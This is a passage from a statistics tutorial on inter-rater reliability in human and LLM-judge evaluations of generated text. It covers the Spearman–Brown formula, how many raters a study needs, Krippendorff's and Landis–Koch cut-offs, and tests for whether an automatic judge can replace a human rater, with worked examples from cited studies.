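
Averaging $k$ raters leaves the quality as it is and divides the error variance by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

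$$r_k = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\,\sigma_s^2}{k\,\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2$ turns $\sigma_s^2$ into $r_1$ and $\sigma_e^2$ into $1-r_1$, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

A reliability of 0.4 for one rater becomes 0.67 for the average of three and 0.77 for the average of five.

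| One rater | Average of 2 | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The first few extra raters make the most difference. A panel of three is clearly better than one rater, but its ratings are still unreliable if individual raters hardly agree.

The formula should start from alpha or the agreement ICC if differences in rater strictness count as error, and from the consistency ICC if they don't. For the six outputs, the consistency ICC of 0.93 becomes 0.98 for the average of all three raters, which equals Cronbach's alpha for that panel.

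The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If all three raters like long answers, averaging their scores does not remove that preference, and it raises $r_k$ just as real differences in quality would. Three colleagues from one laboratory probably share more preferences than three strangers do.

Readers need to know whether a paper reports the reliability of a single rater or of the raters' average. A reliability of 0.80 could describe the average of two raters whose individual reliability is 0.67, or the average of 12 whose individual reliability is 0.25.

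### Choosing the number of raters in advance

The second case is a real study. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) asked 14 AI models to turn a given shape into the most original drawing they could, and had crowd workers rate each drawing from 1 to 5 for how creative it was and how recognizable its subject was. In a pilot with 30 drawings, the researchers estimated the reliability of a single rater at 0.33 for creativity and 0.42 for recognizability.

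They wanted the average rating to have a reliability of at least 0.75. Setting $r_k$ to 0.75 in the Spearman–Brown formula and solving for the number of raters gives

$$k = \frac{3(1-r_1)}{r_1}$$

rounded up. With 0.33 for creativity, this is seven raters. But an estimate from 30 drawings is rough, so they used the lower end of its one-sided 95% interval, which was 0.21, and got 12. Recognizability needed eight by the same rule, and they collected 12 ratings for both questions.

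The caution was justified, because ordinal alpha for creativity was only 0.25 in the main study. The average of 12 raters had a reliability of 0.80, above the target. Seven raters would have reached about 0.70, and three would have reached 0.50.

The interval came from resampling the 30 drawings, so it didn't allow for the pilot's raters being unusual. That could partly explain why the main study's figure was lower than the pilot's, although 0.25 is still within the accepted margin. Each crowd worker rated 30 drawings, so the main study involved about 1,200 people, and an unusual group of 12 could affect only one batch. If the same 12 people had rated everything, the calculated reliability would have been the same, but the results would have depended much more on who those people were.

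PainterBench's approach is also practical for small studies. A pilot with three raters and 30 outputs won't estimate $r_1$ precisely, but it can show, before anyone spends the whole budget, that three raters are far too few.

### How many raters a ranking needs

Rankings of systems can be stable even when individual ratings are noisy. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) studied how many people a stable ranking takes by comparing seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. More than 1,900 native speakers listened to pairs of recordings and chose the better one, over 120,000 times in all. Choosing between recordings instead of rating them from 1 to 5 removes differences in strictness but not differences in taste.

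The researchers then estimated the ranking from smaller groups of raters and computed rho against the ranking from all raters. Rho reached 0.95 with about 100 raters when they compared all seven systems, and with about 200 when they compared five.

Comparing fewer systems takes more raters, probably because a rho threshold of 0.95 is stricter for short rankings. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven systems gives a rho of 0.96, which passes, but the same swap in a ranking of five gives 0.90, which fails.

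Even when the order of the systems is stable, some positions in it can still be uncertain. With 100 raters and seven systems, the 95% intervals around the systems' scores were about 21 points wide on average. With all 1,900 raters, the first system led the second by 72 points, but the second led the third by only five, which was too close to separate them.

Despite these figures, a panel of three may still be useful for comparing systems. If 100 raters were spread evenly across the ten languages, each language would have only about ten. The number needed also depends on how far apart the systems are, and a small panel can detect a large gap. But it can't show that most people would share its preference. Suppose every rater on a panel prefers system X to system Y, and treat the panel as a random sample of possible raters.

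| Raters, all preferring X | Chance of a unanimous panel if people in general are evenly split | Share of all raters who might prefer X, lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 37% |
| 5 | 6% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 74% |

If three raters all prefer X, most of the population could still prefer Y. Five raters who all prefer X are just enough to make a majority for X likely, and ten are good evidence of one. Rating more outputs doesn't change these numbers, because it makes each person's preference clearer without adding people. If the raters all come from one office, the evidence is weaker than the table indicates.

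### What to report for a panel of three

A panel of three is small enough for a paper to show nearly everything about it. For the six outputs, a full report could be this short:

Three raters independently scored all six outputs from 1 to 5. Their mean scores were 3.83, 3.50 and 2.83. Ordinal alpha was 0.75 with all three raters, 0.77 without rater A, 0.65 without B and 0.83 without C. Spearman's rho was 0.89 for two pairs of raters and 1.00 for the third. A jackknife over outputs, using interval alpha, gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.95. This interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of raters.

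If the study uses the average of the three scores, the report should also give the reliability of that average, labeled as such. If the study compares systems, the report should give each rater's mean score for each system. Researchers should also describe how they found the raters and say whether the raters helped write the instructions. They should publish the table of scores with a label for each rater, so that readers can recompute the results without a given rater.

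Three raters can't show that people in general prefer X, so if all three preferred it, researchers should report only that. To support the broader claim, they should usually spend any remaining budget on more raters before more outputs, ideally people outside the team who work only from the written instructions. In *SocialPersona*, three people took about five hours in total to rate the 30 responses, so a fourth would have needed less than two hours.

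## How high a value is high enough

Researchers usually judge whether an ordinal alpha such as 0.75 is good by looking it up on a published scale. The common scales give conflicting answers, and the two most popular date from 1977 and 1980.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Krippendorff's scale is the stricter of the two. As Amidei and colleagues summarise it, data with a value of 0.8 or more are good, data between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and researchers should discard anything lower. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for the text-coding software ATLAS.ti, gives his 2019 advice, which is to aim for 1.000, treat 0.800 as reliable in most cases, and accept nothing below 0.667. These are defaults. Krippendorff says the right threshold depends on how serious a wrong conclusion would be, so a study that affects patients' treatment needs a higher one than an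 exploratory study.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook about content analysts, who scored texts by hand on two variables and tested whether the variables were correlated. Krippendorff observed that these correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8.

Unreliable scores weaken a correlation by a predictable amount. Under a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.80, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.32, which needs about 40 items to reach significance. If both are 0.667, it appears as 0.27, which needs about 55. The correlation weakens gradually as reliability falls, with no sudden change at 0.80, and a larger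 sample makes up for the lost statistical power.

The argument also assumes that disagreements are random. Reidsma and Carletta tested this by simulating 3,000 items with known labels, adding errors like those of human coders, and training a small neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even from unreliable labels. But when the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high. If the true pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

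### One value, two verdicts

Landis and Koch (1977) proposed the other popular scale, for kappa on categorical data. Researchers now apply it to alpha as well.

| Value | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Discard |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Discard |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Discard |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Discard |
| 0.61 to 0.66 | Substantial | Discard |
| 0.67 to 0.79 | Substantial | Tentative |
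| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Good |

The alpha of 0.65 for coverage in *SocialPersona* is therefore "substantial" on one scale and grounds for throwing the ratings away on the other.

According to James, psychometric and medical researchers often treat intraclass correlations above 0.75 as strong. But 0.75 for the average of five raters corresponds to 0.375 for one rater, which is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

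Whether the same ratings pass a cut-off can also depend on the version of alpha. On Krippendorff's 12-item example, ordinal alpha is 0.815 and ratio alpha, which measures differences relative to the size of the scores, is 0.797. On Hayes and Krippendorff's 40 newspaper articles, ordinal alpha is 0.76 and ratio alpha is 0.66. Ratio alpha is wrong for a scale without a true zero.

Correlations have verbal scales too, though James notes that the boundaries between "weak", "moderate" and "strong" aren't fixed. Reidsma and Carletta cite a convention, based on the psychologist Jacob Cohen's work, that counts 0.3 as a large association between a feature and a five-way label. Conventions like this describe how strongly two different things are related, and two people scoring the same quality should match much more closely.

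A more useful guide is how often two raters would put a random pair of outputs in the same order. The percentages below assume roughly normal scores without ties.

| Rho | Same order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A rho of 0.5, which many papers would call moderate, means that the raters disagree about which output is better in a third of all pairs.

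### How evaluations fare

Most human evaluations of generated text fall short on Krippendorff's scale. Amidei and colleagues surveyed 135 papers on language generation from 2008 to 2018, and only 24 (18%) reported agreement between raters. Five used Krippendorff's alpha, which averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.90. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.53 and Cohen's kappa 0.40. Only five of the 24 referred to a scale for interpreting agreement values.

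Each of these averages comes from four or five papers, and some of the low values probably reflect the choice of statistic. Nine of the 24 papers used a coefficient that didn't suit their data, such as Fleiss' kappa on interval scores.

Reporting of rater agreement has improved since then, but its quality is still uneven. In the review by Mei and colleagues, about half of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement. James cites a 2024 analysis of 591 language datasets that found many papers report kappa-type values without accounting for uneven categories, sample size or the annotators' expertise.

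Low values are also normal for some tasks. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) gives typical ranges of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic and 0.3 to 0.5 for comparing users' preferences. Applying Krippendorff's cut-offs would rule out using human ratings of toxicity.

### The chance of missing the bar

Comparing an estimate with a cut-off ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. Hayes and Krippendorff instead estimate the probability that alpha for all the material, not only the sampled items, is below a chosen minimum. Their software calculates this as the share of bootstrap samples with an alpha below the minimum.

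The newspaper articles had an alpha of 0.76, with about a 95% chance of missing 0.80 and about a 1% chance of missing 0.70. Hayes and Krippendorff conclude that a project requiring 0.80 would be in serious trouble, while one requiring 0.70 would run little risk.

That second conclusion is too optimistic, because their bootstrap resamples pairs of ratings and so overstates the amount of evidence. Resampling whole articles from the public ratings instead gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.84 for interval alpha, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 from resampling pairs. Interval alpha is almost identical to ordinal alpha on these data.

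| Minimum alpha | Chance of missing it, drawing pairs | Chance of missing it, by article |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95% | 83% |
| 0.70 | 1% | 15% |
| 0.67 | 0.04% | 6% |

This is still a better question than whether 0.76 counts as "substantial". It also shows that researchers who want to be confident of meeting a cut-off need an alpha above it. With 40 articles like these, alpha would have to be about 0.86 for the chance of missing 0.80 to fall to 5%. The calculation also covers only these five observers.

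### Forty-six models in three tiers

Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, used Krippendorff's cut-offs to sort language models. They wrote 150 synthetic interviews with refugees, and two experienced people assigned each to one of nine categories, such as food, physical safety or education, by the main need it expressed. The two differed on eight interviews, for an alpha of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled the disagreements. Forty-six model configurations then did the same task seven times each, and the researchers computed nominal alpha between each configuration's most frequent answers and the final human labels.

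Marston and colleagues classed 32 configurations as reliable (alpha of 0.80 or more), six as tentative and eight as unreliable. The 95% intervals within the reliable tier overlapped so much that alpha couldn't separate most pairs of models, and they analysed the models' errors instead.

Small changes can also move a model between tiers. A difference of one interview in 150 changes alpha by about 0.008, which is enough to separate Gemma-4-26b (0.664, unreliable) from GPT-5.4-mini (0.672, tentative). About three interviews separate the weakest reliable model (0.807) from the best tentative one (0.786). The paper puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning (0.651) in the tentative tier in one passage and in the unreliable tier in another.

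An alpha near 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.07. With 150 interviews, a model's measured alpha must be about 0.86 for us to be 95% sure that its true alpha is above 0.80, and only about half of the 32 reliable configurations reach that. Marston and colleagues could have reported each model's chance of falling below 0.80, which would have avoided treating 0.79 and 0.80 as very different results.

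### A second panel as the yardstick

Wong and colleagues think that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks, and would instead compare one panel with another that rates the same items. Their data contain about four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by separate groups of raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

They measure agreement within each panel and then between panels. The between-panel measure, cross-kappa, has the same form as alpha:

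$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

Here $d_o$ is the average disagreement between a score from one panel and a score from the other for the same item, and $d_e$ is the average disagreement when scores from the two panels are paired regardless of item. Raters who disagree among themselves can't agree closely with anyone else, so Wong and colleagues also divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two panels' own reliabilities. This reverses Spearman's shrinkage, and the result approximates the correlation that the two panels' average scores would have without rating error.

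| Emotion | Panels | Agreement within each | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Raters in Kuala Lumpur had "substantial" agreement about contentment, but raters in Mexico City did not share their idea of it at all. No cut-off applied to a single panel could have revealed this difference. For awe, agreement was "slight" within each city, but the two panels' averages followed much the same pattern.

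One person's judgement of awe still gives very little information about a video, however closely the panel averages match. The normalised value is also unstable when the reliabilities are low, because its denominator is small. Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals for future work.

The idea suits small studies because a second panel of three can score a random subset of the outputs in a few hours. If three colleagues reach 0.75 among themselves and three outsiders reach 0.70, but agreement between the groups is 0.35, the colleagues probably share an understanding that isn't in the written instructions. If all three figures are about 0.40, the cause is more likely to be the task or the instructions than those particular people.

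### Setting the bar from the decision

Researchers can also derive the cut-off from the amount of error they can tolerate. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* does this for a task in which people take time measurements from video. The researchers averaged three experts' results into a reference set of 300 measurements and simulated 4,900 evaluators with different amounts of systematic and random error. They then found the largest percentage error that could accompany each value of alpha and used this to choose a cut-off. When they tested a new group of trained people, everyone had an alpha above 0.9, well over the usual cut-off of 0.8, but one person had too much error and failed the new cut-off.

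The same reasoning can lead to a lower bar. The next table compares two uses of a score, assuming that quality and rating errors are normally distributed and that the errors are independent. "Reliability" means the reliability of the score the study uses, which may be a panel's average.

| Reliability | Outputs on the wrong side of a pass mark set at the median | Outputs per system needed to match 100 rated without error |
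|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 28% | 250 |
| 0.667 | 20% | 150 |
| 0.80 | 15% | 125 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 111 |

For decisions about single outputs, even a reliability of 0.80 is poor, and reducing errors to 5% would take about 0.98. For comparing systems' averages, 0.40 is workable if the team can rate two and a half times as many outputs. More outputs don't help if the raters share a bias.

Some mistakes are also more serious than others, which a cut-off on alpha can't take into account. Marston and colleagues added a second test, which a model passed only if fewer than 1% of its answers named a need that was absent from the interview. GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort failed with 3.6%, despite an alpha of 0.876. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning had a lower alpha, 0.838, but passed with 0.1% because in most of its errors it chose a real but secondary need. This is a sensible rule for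 an aid organisation, but the researchers didn't preregister their plan, so readers can't tell whether they chose 1% before seeing the results.

Setting the threshold in advance matters because a team that waits can usually find a scale that describes its result favorably. For example, a team could commit to publishing only the comparison between systems if more than 15% of outputs would fall on the wrong side of the pass mark. Meeting that limit requires a reliability of 0.80 for the panel's average. With three raters whose errors are unrelated, each rater needs a reliability of only about 0.57, a level at which the team would discard the data under Krippendorff's scale.

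## Checking an automatic judge against a few people

When a team has too few people to rate every output, it usually has an LLM judge score everything and checks the judge against a few people on a sample. Researchers compute alpha or rho between the judge and the people, then compare it with the same statistic among the people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Correlation* that this comparison can make a judge look better than it is.

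### When one rater is a model

Part of their objection is that alpha treats raters as interchangeable, which is doubtful when one of them is a model. Human errors are partly random. A tired rater may misread an output, but another rater, or the same one a day later, would probably not make the same mistake, so the error shows up as disagreement. A model's errors are more often systematic. If it marks down every summary that opens with a short sentence, it will do so every time, and its scores will agree across runs.

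Elangovan and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet three sets of sentence pairs and had it decide 20 times for each pair whether one sentence follows from the other. Alpha was 0.96 or 0.97 among the runs, but only 0.63 to 0.74 between the model's most frequent answers and the most frequent human answers.

Alpha is still useful for checking a judge. A team that wants a judge to do a person's work needs to know whether the two are interchangeable, and a low alpha is reasonable evidence that they aren't. The danger is that a systematic fault can go unnoticed when the overall alpha is respectable.

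### Items on which people agree

The clearest example comes from SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts each scored from 1 to 5 on several qualities. One of the automatic judges was Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, and its score for each summary was the median of 20 runs. These are the results for coherence.

| Summaries | Alpha among the experts | Alpha, judge and expert median | Rho, judge and expert median |
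|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| All three experts gave the same score (12%) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| All three gave different scores (21%) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The judge has an alpha of only 0.35 on the summaries where the experts had no doubts, and it beats the experts only where they disagree with one another. Its overall results still make it seem nearly as good as an expert. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human ratings make judges falsely appear to approximate the human consensus. They recommend stratifying the results, or reporting them separately for items with high and low human agreement.

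They illustrate the illusion with a simulation in which a labeller picks answers at random. Two simulated people judge each item as 0 or 1. When they disagree, a random label always matches one of them, so on those items it agrees with each person half the time, while the two people never agree. If both answers are equally common and the people agree on a share $f$ of the items, their alpha is about $2f-1$, and the random labeller's alpha with either person is about zero. When the people agree on 40% of items, their alpha is −0.20, so the random labeller looks better. When they agree on 90%, their alpha is 0.80.

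The simulation is a good warning about disputed items, but a random labeller scores better than the people only when their own alpha is below zero. The simulation therefore can't explain why a judge does well across a whole dataset on which people agree better than chance.

Stratifying can mislead similarly, because selecting the items on which everyone agreed guarantees a human alpha of 1.00, which even a fourth person wouldn't reach when compared with the others. For example, if half of the outputs deserve to pass and four people each independently give the right pass-or-fail verdict 80% of the time, the fourth will disagree with some of the verdicts on which the first three agreed.

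| Outputs | Alpha among the three | Alpha, fourth person and majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Unanimous (52%) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Split two to one (48%) | −0.33 | 0.36 |

The fourth person does better than the others overall and on the split outputs but worse on the unanimous ones, just as a judge would. So a judge's alpha falling short of the people's 1.00 on unanimous outputs is poor evidence that the judge is worse than a person. A more useful check is whether the judge does better on unanimous items than on the full set, as the fourth person does. Claude 3 Sonnet passed this check on one set of sentence pairs, where its alpha rose from 0.72 overall to 0.83 on unanimous items. Mistral failed it for coherence, where its alpha fell from 0.49 to 0.35.

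However, Mistral's rho rose slightly on the unanimous summaries, so the judge could still tell better summaries from worse ones. Its problem was that it avoided the ends of the scale, where the experts agreed most. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. LLaMA2-70B had a similar mismatch between rho and alpha in the Bloomberg study of legal search.

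The overall comparison of 0.49 with 0.55 also makes the judge look better than it should. The 0.55 is the agreement between individual experts, while the 0.49 is the judge's agreement with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. Against a single randomly chosen expert, the judge's alpha was 0.42.

### Comparing distributions of scores

When the task is a matter of taste, a single median may represent the raters poorly. For such tasks, Elangovan and colleagues propose an additional measure, the binned Jensen–Shannon divergence. It groups the items by their median human score and compares, within each group, how often people and the judge used each score. If $P$ and $M$ are the two distributions and $Q$ is their average, the divergence for one group is

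$$JS = \tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} + \tfrac12\sum_c M(c)\log_2\frac{M(c)}{Q(c)}$$

It is 0 if people and the judge used each score at the same rate and 1 if they had no score in common. The final figure is the average over the groups, weighted by the number of items in each.

In their worked example, people scored output A 2, 2 and 3, output B 1, 2 and 2, and output C 2, 3 and 3. A judge scored each output twice, giving A 3 and 2, B 1 and 1, and C 2 and 2. The median human score is 2 for both A and B, so they form one group. C has a median of 3 and forms another. The formula gives 0.14 for the first group and 0.46 for the second, for a weighted average of 0.25.

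But the paper reports 0.39 for this example, because its code uses natural logarithms and takes the square root of each group's divergence. This makes the largest possible value about 0.83, not 1. Mistral's coherence values, 0.36 on all summaries and 0.69 on the unanimous ones, are on this same scale.

Another example in the paper is meant to show the advantage of the new measure. One judge gives the same three outputs 3, 1 and 2, and another gives them 1, 3 and 4. Each score is one point from the human median, so alpha is −0.06 for both judges. Rho is 0.00 for the first judge and 0.87 for the second. The divergence is lower (better) for the first judge, at 0.56 against 0.65, because for each output at least one person on the panel gave the same score as that judge. Elangovan and colleagues call the first judge the good one, which is reasonable if the aim is to imitate the range of human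 opinion. But the second judge correctly ranked C highest and would be more useful for picking the best output.

The measure has two weaknesses for small studies. It compares totals within a group, so a judge can match the human distribution while giving the scores to the wrong items, as the paper acknowledges. The groups are also small, with about six outputs each when thirty are spread over five possible medians, so even a fourth human rater would show a sizeable divergence by chance. A team should therefore compute a baseline by leaving out one person at a time and measuring that person's divergence from the others.

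### Sixteen managers and one judge

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), an automatic judge seems to do far better than people. The study tested whether clarifying an ambiguous business problem improves a model's advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it respected the constraints, whether an executive would agree with it, how well it was justified and how easily a manager could act on it. To check the judge, 16 practising managers scored the advice for ten scenarios on the same criteria, giving 40 scores each.

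The mean rho between pairs of managers was 0.158, and the rho between the judge and the managers' average was 0.715. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the experts' combined opinion more consistently than one expert follows another.

That is true of the numbers, but the comparison is unequal. The judge's scores are compared with an average of 16 people, in which much of the individual noise cancels out, while each manager is compared with one other noisy person. The human figure to set beside 0.715 is the correlation between one manager and the average of the other 15. If all scores have the same variance and the mean correlation between two people is $\bar\rho$, the covariance of one person with the sum of $k$ others is $k\bar\rho$, and the variance of that sum is $k + k(k-1)\bar\rho$. The expected correlation is therefore

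$$\frac{k\bar\rho}{\sqrt{k+k(k-1)\bar\rho}}=\frac{\sqrt{15}\times 0.158}{\sqrt{1+14\times 0.158}}\approx 0.34$$

So one manager would reach about 0.34. By the reverse calculation, a judge with a rho of 0.715 against the average of 16 managers should have a mean rho of about 0.33 with individual managers, compared with 0.16 between two managers. The judge's figure is still about twice the managers', down from more than four times. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rho. The researchers have all the scores, so they could compute both figures directly.

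The lead comes from only ten scenarios. The judge's rho was 0.70 for agreement with the advice, and with ten items the 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.93. For actionability, rho was 0.53 and not significant. Both the judge and the managers gave high scores on that criterion, so there were few differences to rank.

Rho also doesn't reflect the largest difference between the judge and the managers, which is that the judge was much stricter. Its mean score was 3.53, and theirs was 4.58. It was within one point of the managers' average on 57.5% of the 40 scores, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues call acceptable practical agreement. But the managers' scores were so high that a judge that gave everything a 5 would have been within one point on at least 60%.

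They chose rank correlations because, citing Elangovan and colleagues, they consider agreement measures unsuitable for comparing a machine with a panel. The fact that people and models aren't interchangeable is a reason to look at agreement more closely, though, because agreement shows differences in strictness. The choice does little harm to the study's main result, which compares the judge's scores for clarified and unclarified problems, because a constant strictness cancels out in that comparison. But the judge's average of 3.53 shouldn't be read as the score that managers would have given.

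### The alternative annotator test

A fair comparison measures the judge and a human rater against the same other raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a procedure for this with at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each rater in turn and tests whether the judge is closer to the remaining raters than the omitted person is.

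For ordered scores, closeness on an item is measured by the root mean squared difference from the remaining raters' scores. For categories, it is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. For example, suppose a judge gave 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 to the six outputs scored by the invented panel in the section on alpha, and we leave out rater C, who gave 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4.

| Output | A and B | C | Judge | Closer to A and B |
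|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | Judge |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | Judge |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 3 | 4 | Judge |
| 5 | 5, 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 6 | 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

A tie counts for both sides. The judge is at least as close as C on all six outputs, so its advantage probability over C is 1.00, and C's over the judge is 0.50. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's probability exceeds C's probability minus a margin $\varepsilon$, which is allowed because a judge is cheaper than a person. The test is repeated for A and B, with a correction for running several tests on overlapping data. The judge passes if it wins this test against at least half of the raters.

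Six outputs are far too few for the t-test, which needs at least 30. A panel of three also makes the test hard to pass, because the judge must beat two of the three people to beat at least half. After the correction, that requires two p-values of about 0.018 or less, or all three of about 0.027 or less.

The number of items needed depends heavily on the margin. Suppose a judge is as good as the person it is compared with, because it is closer on a quarter of the items, further away on another quarter and tied on the rest. To have an even chance of reaching a p-value of 0.018, it needs about 55 items with a margin of 0.2 and about 220 with a margin of 0.1. Judges that are better than the raters need fewer.

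Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the test is easier for a judge when the people are more expensive. The margin can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four 2024 models on ten datasets, every model failed on nearly every dataset with a margin below 0.05, and nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3. Researchers who use the test should therefore choose the margin before seeing the scores and state it in the paper.

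The test can also pass a judge that gives every output the same score. On SummEval's consistency ratings, 89% of the human scores were 5. Mistral-v3, a small open model that also gave mostly 5s, had an advantage probability of 0.87, while the other models, which gave a 5 only about 30% of the time, were at around 0.45. Calderon and colleagues see this as a strength, because the method captures how closely the distributions match. But both remaining raters gave a 5 on at least 78% of the summaries, and a judge that gave every summary a 5 could not have lost to the excluded rater on any of those. This is the problem of skewed ratings again, and an appendix to the paper corrects for it by giving more weight to rare scores. For a small study, it's simpler to include more weak outputs.

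### Putting the judge into the panel

Another approach is to replace a person with the judge and see whether the panel's alpha changes. In the "statistical Turing test" of *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), He, Leng and colleagues replace each human rater in turn with the judge, compute alpha for each mixed panel, and resample the items to estimate the uncertainty. The judge passes if the data rule out a difference larger than a set margin, in either direction, between the average alpha of the mixed panels and the human alpha. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who rated the same items.

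The paper gives a minimum of four raters and 80 items, but its demonstrations used much larger panels. In one, 19 people per group rated films. In the other, 43 people per group judged the truthfulness of political statements. The model was GPT-4o mini.

| Task | Average margin | Human alpha | Alpha with the model | Alpha with random labels | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | Passed |
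| Political statements | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | Failed |

The results are weak evidence about the model, partly because the panels are large. If everyone rates equally often, one of 43 raters takes part in fewer than 5% of the pairs, so even a useless replacement can hardly change alpha. For the political statements, random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the average margin. The random labels failed the test, but so did the model, whose alpha was almost identical to the human one. The estimates were too noisy for the test to confirm that any replacement was equivalent. He and colleagues attribute the model's failure to the knowledge that fact-checking requires. That may well be difficult for the model, but these alphas don't show it.

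A panel of three would be more sensitive, since each rater is in two thirds of the pairs. But the margin would then come from the difference between two panels of three, which depends mostly on who is in each.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a second group. It draws three human ratings for each item and replaces one of them at random with the judge's. It then compares alpha for the all-human and mixed panels and repeats this on resampled items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, the mixed panel's alpha is no more than a set margin below the human alpha. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, $0.1\,(1-\alpha)$. Since the procedure doesn't track individual raters across items, it also works when crowd workers each rate only a few.

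Mistral would fail this rule on the coherence scores above, although it scored 0.49 against the experts' median. The experts' alpha was 0.55, so the margin is 0.045 and the mixed panel needs an alpha of about 0.505. A mixed panel has one pair of experts and two pairs of an expert and the judge. Mistral's alpha with a single expert was 0.42, so the mixed panel's alpha would be about $(0.55 + 2\times 0.42)/3$, or 0.46.

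Newer models do better, but not on every dataset. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, with up to 300 items each, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. On SummEval, replacing one expert with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65. Every judge passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the Loneliness dataset, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61.

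In simulations, the procedure accepted good judges more often than the two older tests did at the same rate of false acceptances. A bad judge in the basic simulation is just a noisier rater, but real judges also make systematic errors. A check on photographs with known labels is therefore more reassuring. The procedure accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

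Passing the test means little if the human raters hardly agree. In the simulations, a random judge began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. By that rule, the political statements were unsuitable for testing whether a judge could replace a person. A judge can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a minority with a consistent view. A panel of three is unlikely to reveal such a minority.

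### Repeated runs, scales and prompts

An automatic judge can also give the same output different scores on different runs. On SummEval coherence, 20 runs of Mistral had an alpha of 0.78 with one another. If that is the reliability of a single run, a single run's correlation with people should be about $\sqrt{0.78}$, or 88%, of the correlation for an average over very many runs. The rho of 0.56 came from medians of 20 runs, so a single run would probably have reached about 0.50. A team that plans to score each output once should validate the judge with single runs. Setting the model to give the same answer every time hides this variation but doesn't make that one answer a better estimate.

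The grading scale can change the measured agreement even when the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge's and a person's underlying impressions of quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.60. If both report only whether an output is in the better half, the correlation between their verdicts falls to $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.60)$, or 0.41. A judge with 0.41 on a pass-or-fail scale is not necessarily worse than one with 0.60 on a fine scale. Correlations between people shrink in the same way, so the human baseline has to use the same scale as the judge. Binary labels also make the replacement test less sensitive, and Omar and colleagues advise collecting more items for them.

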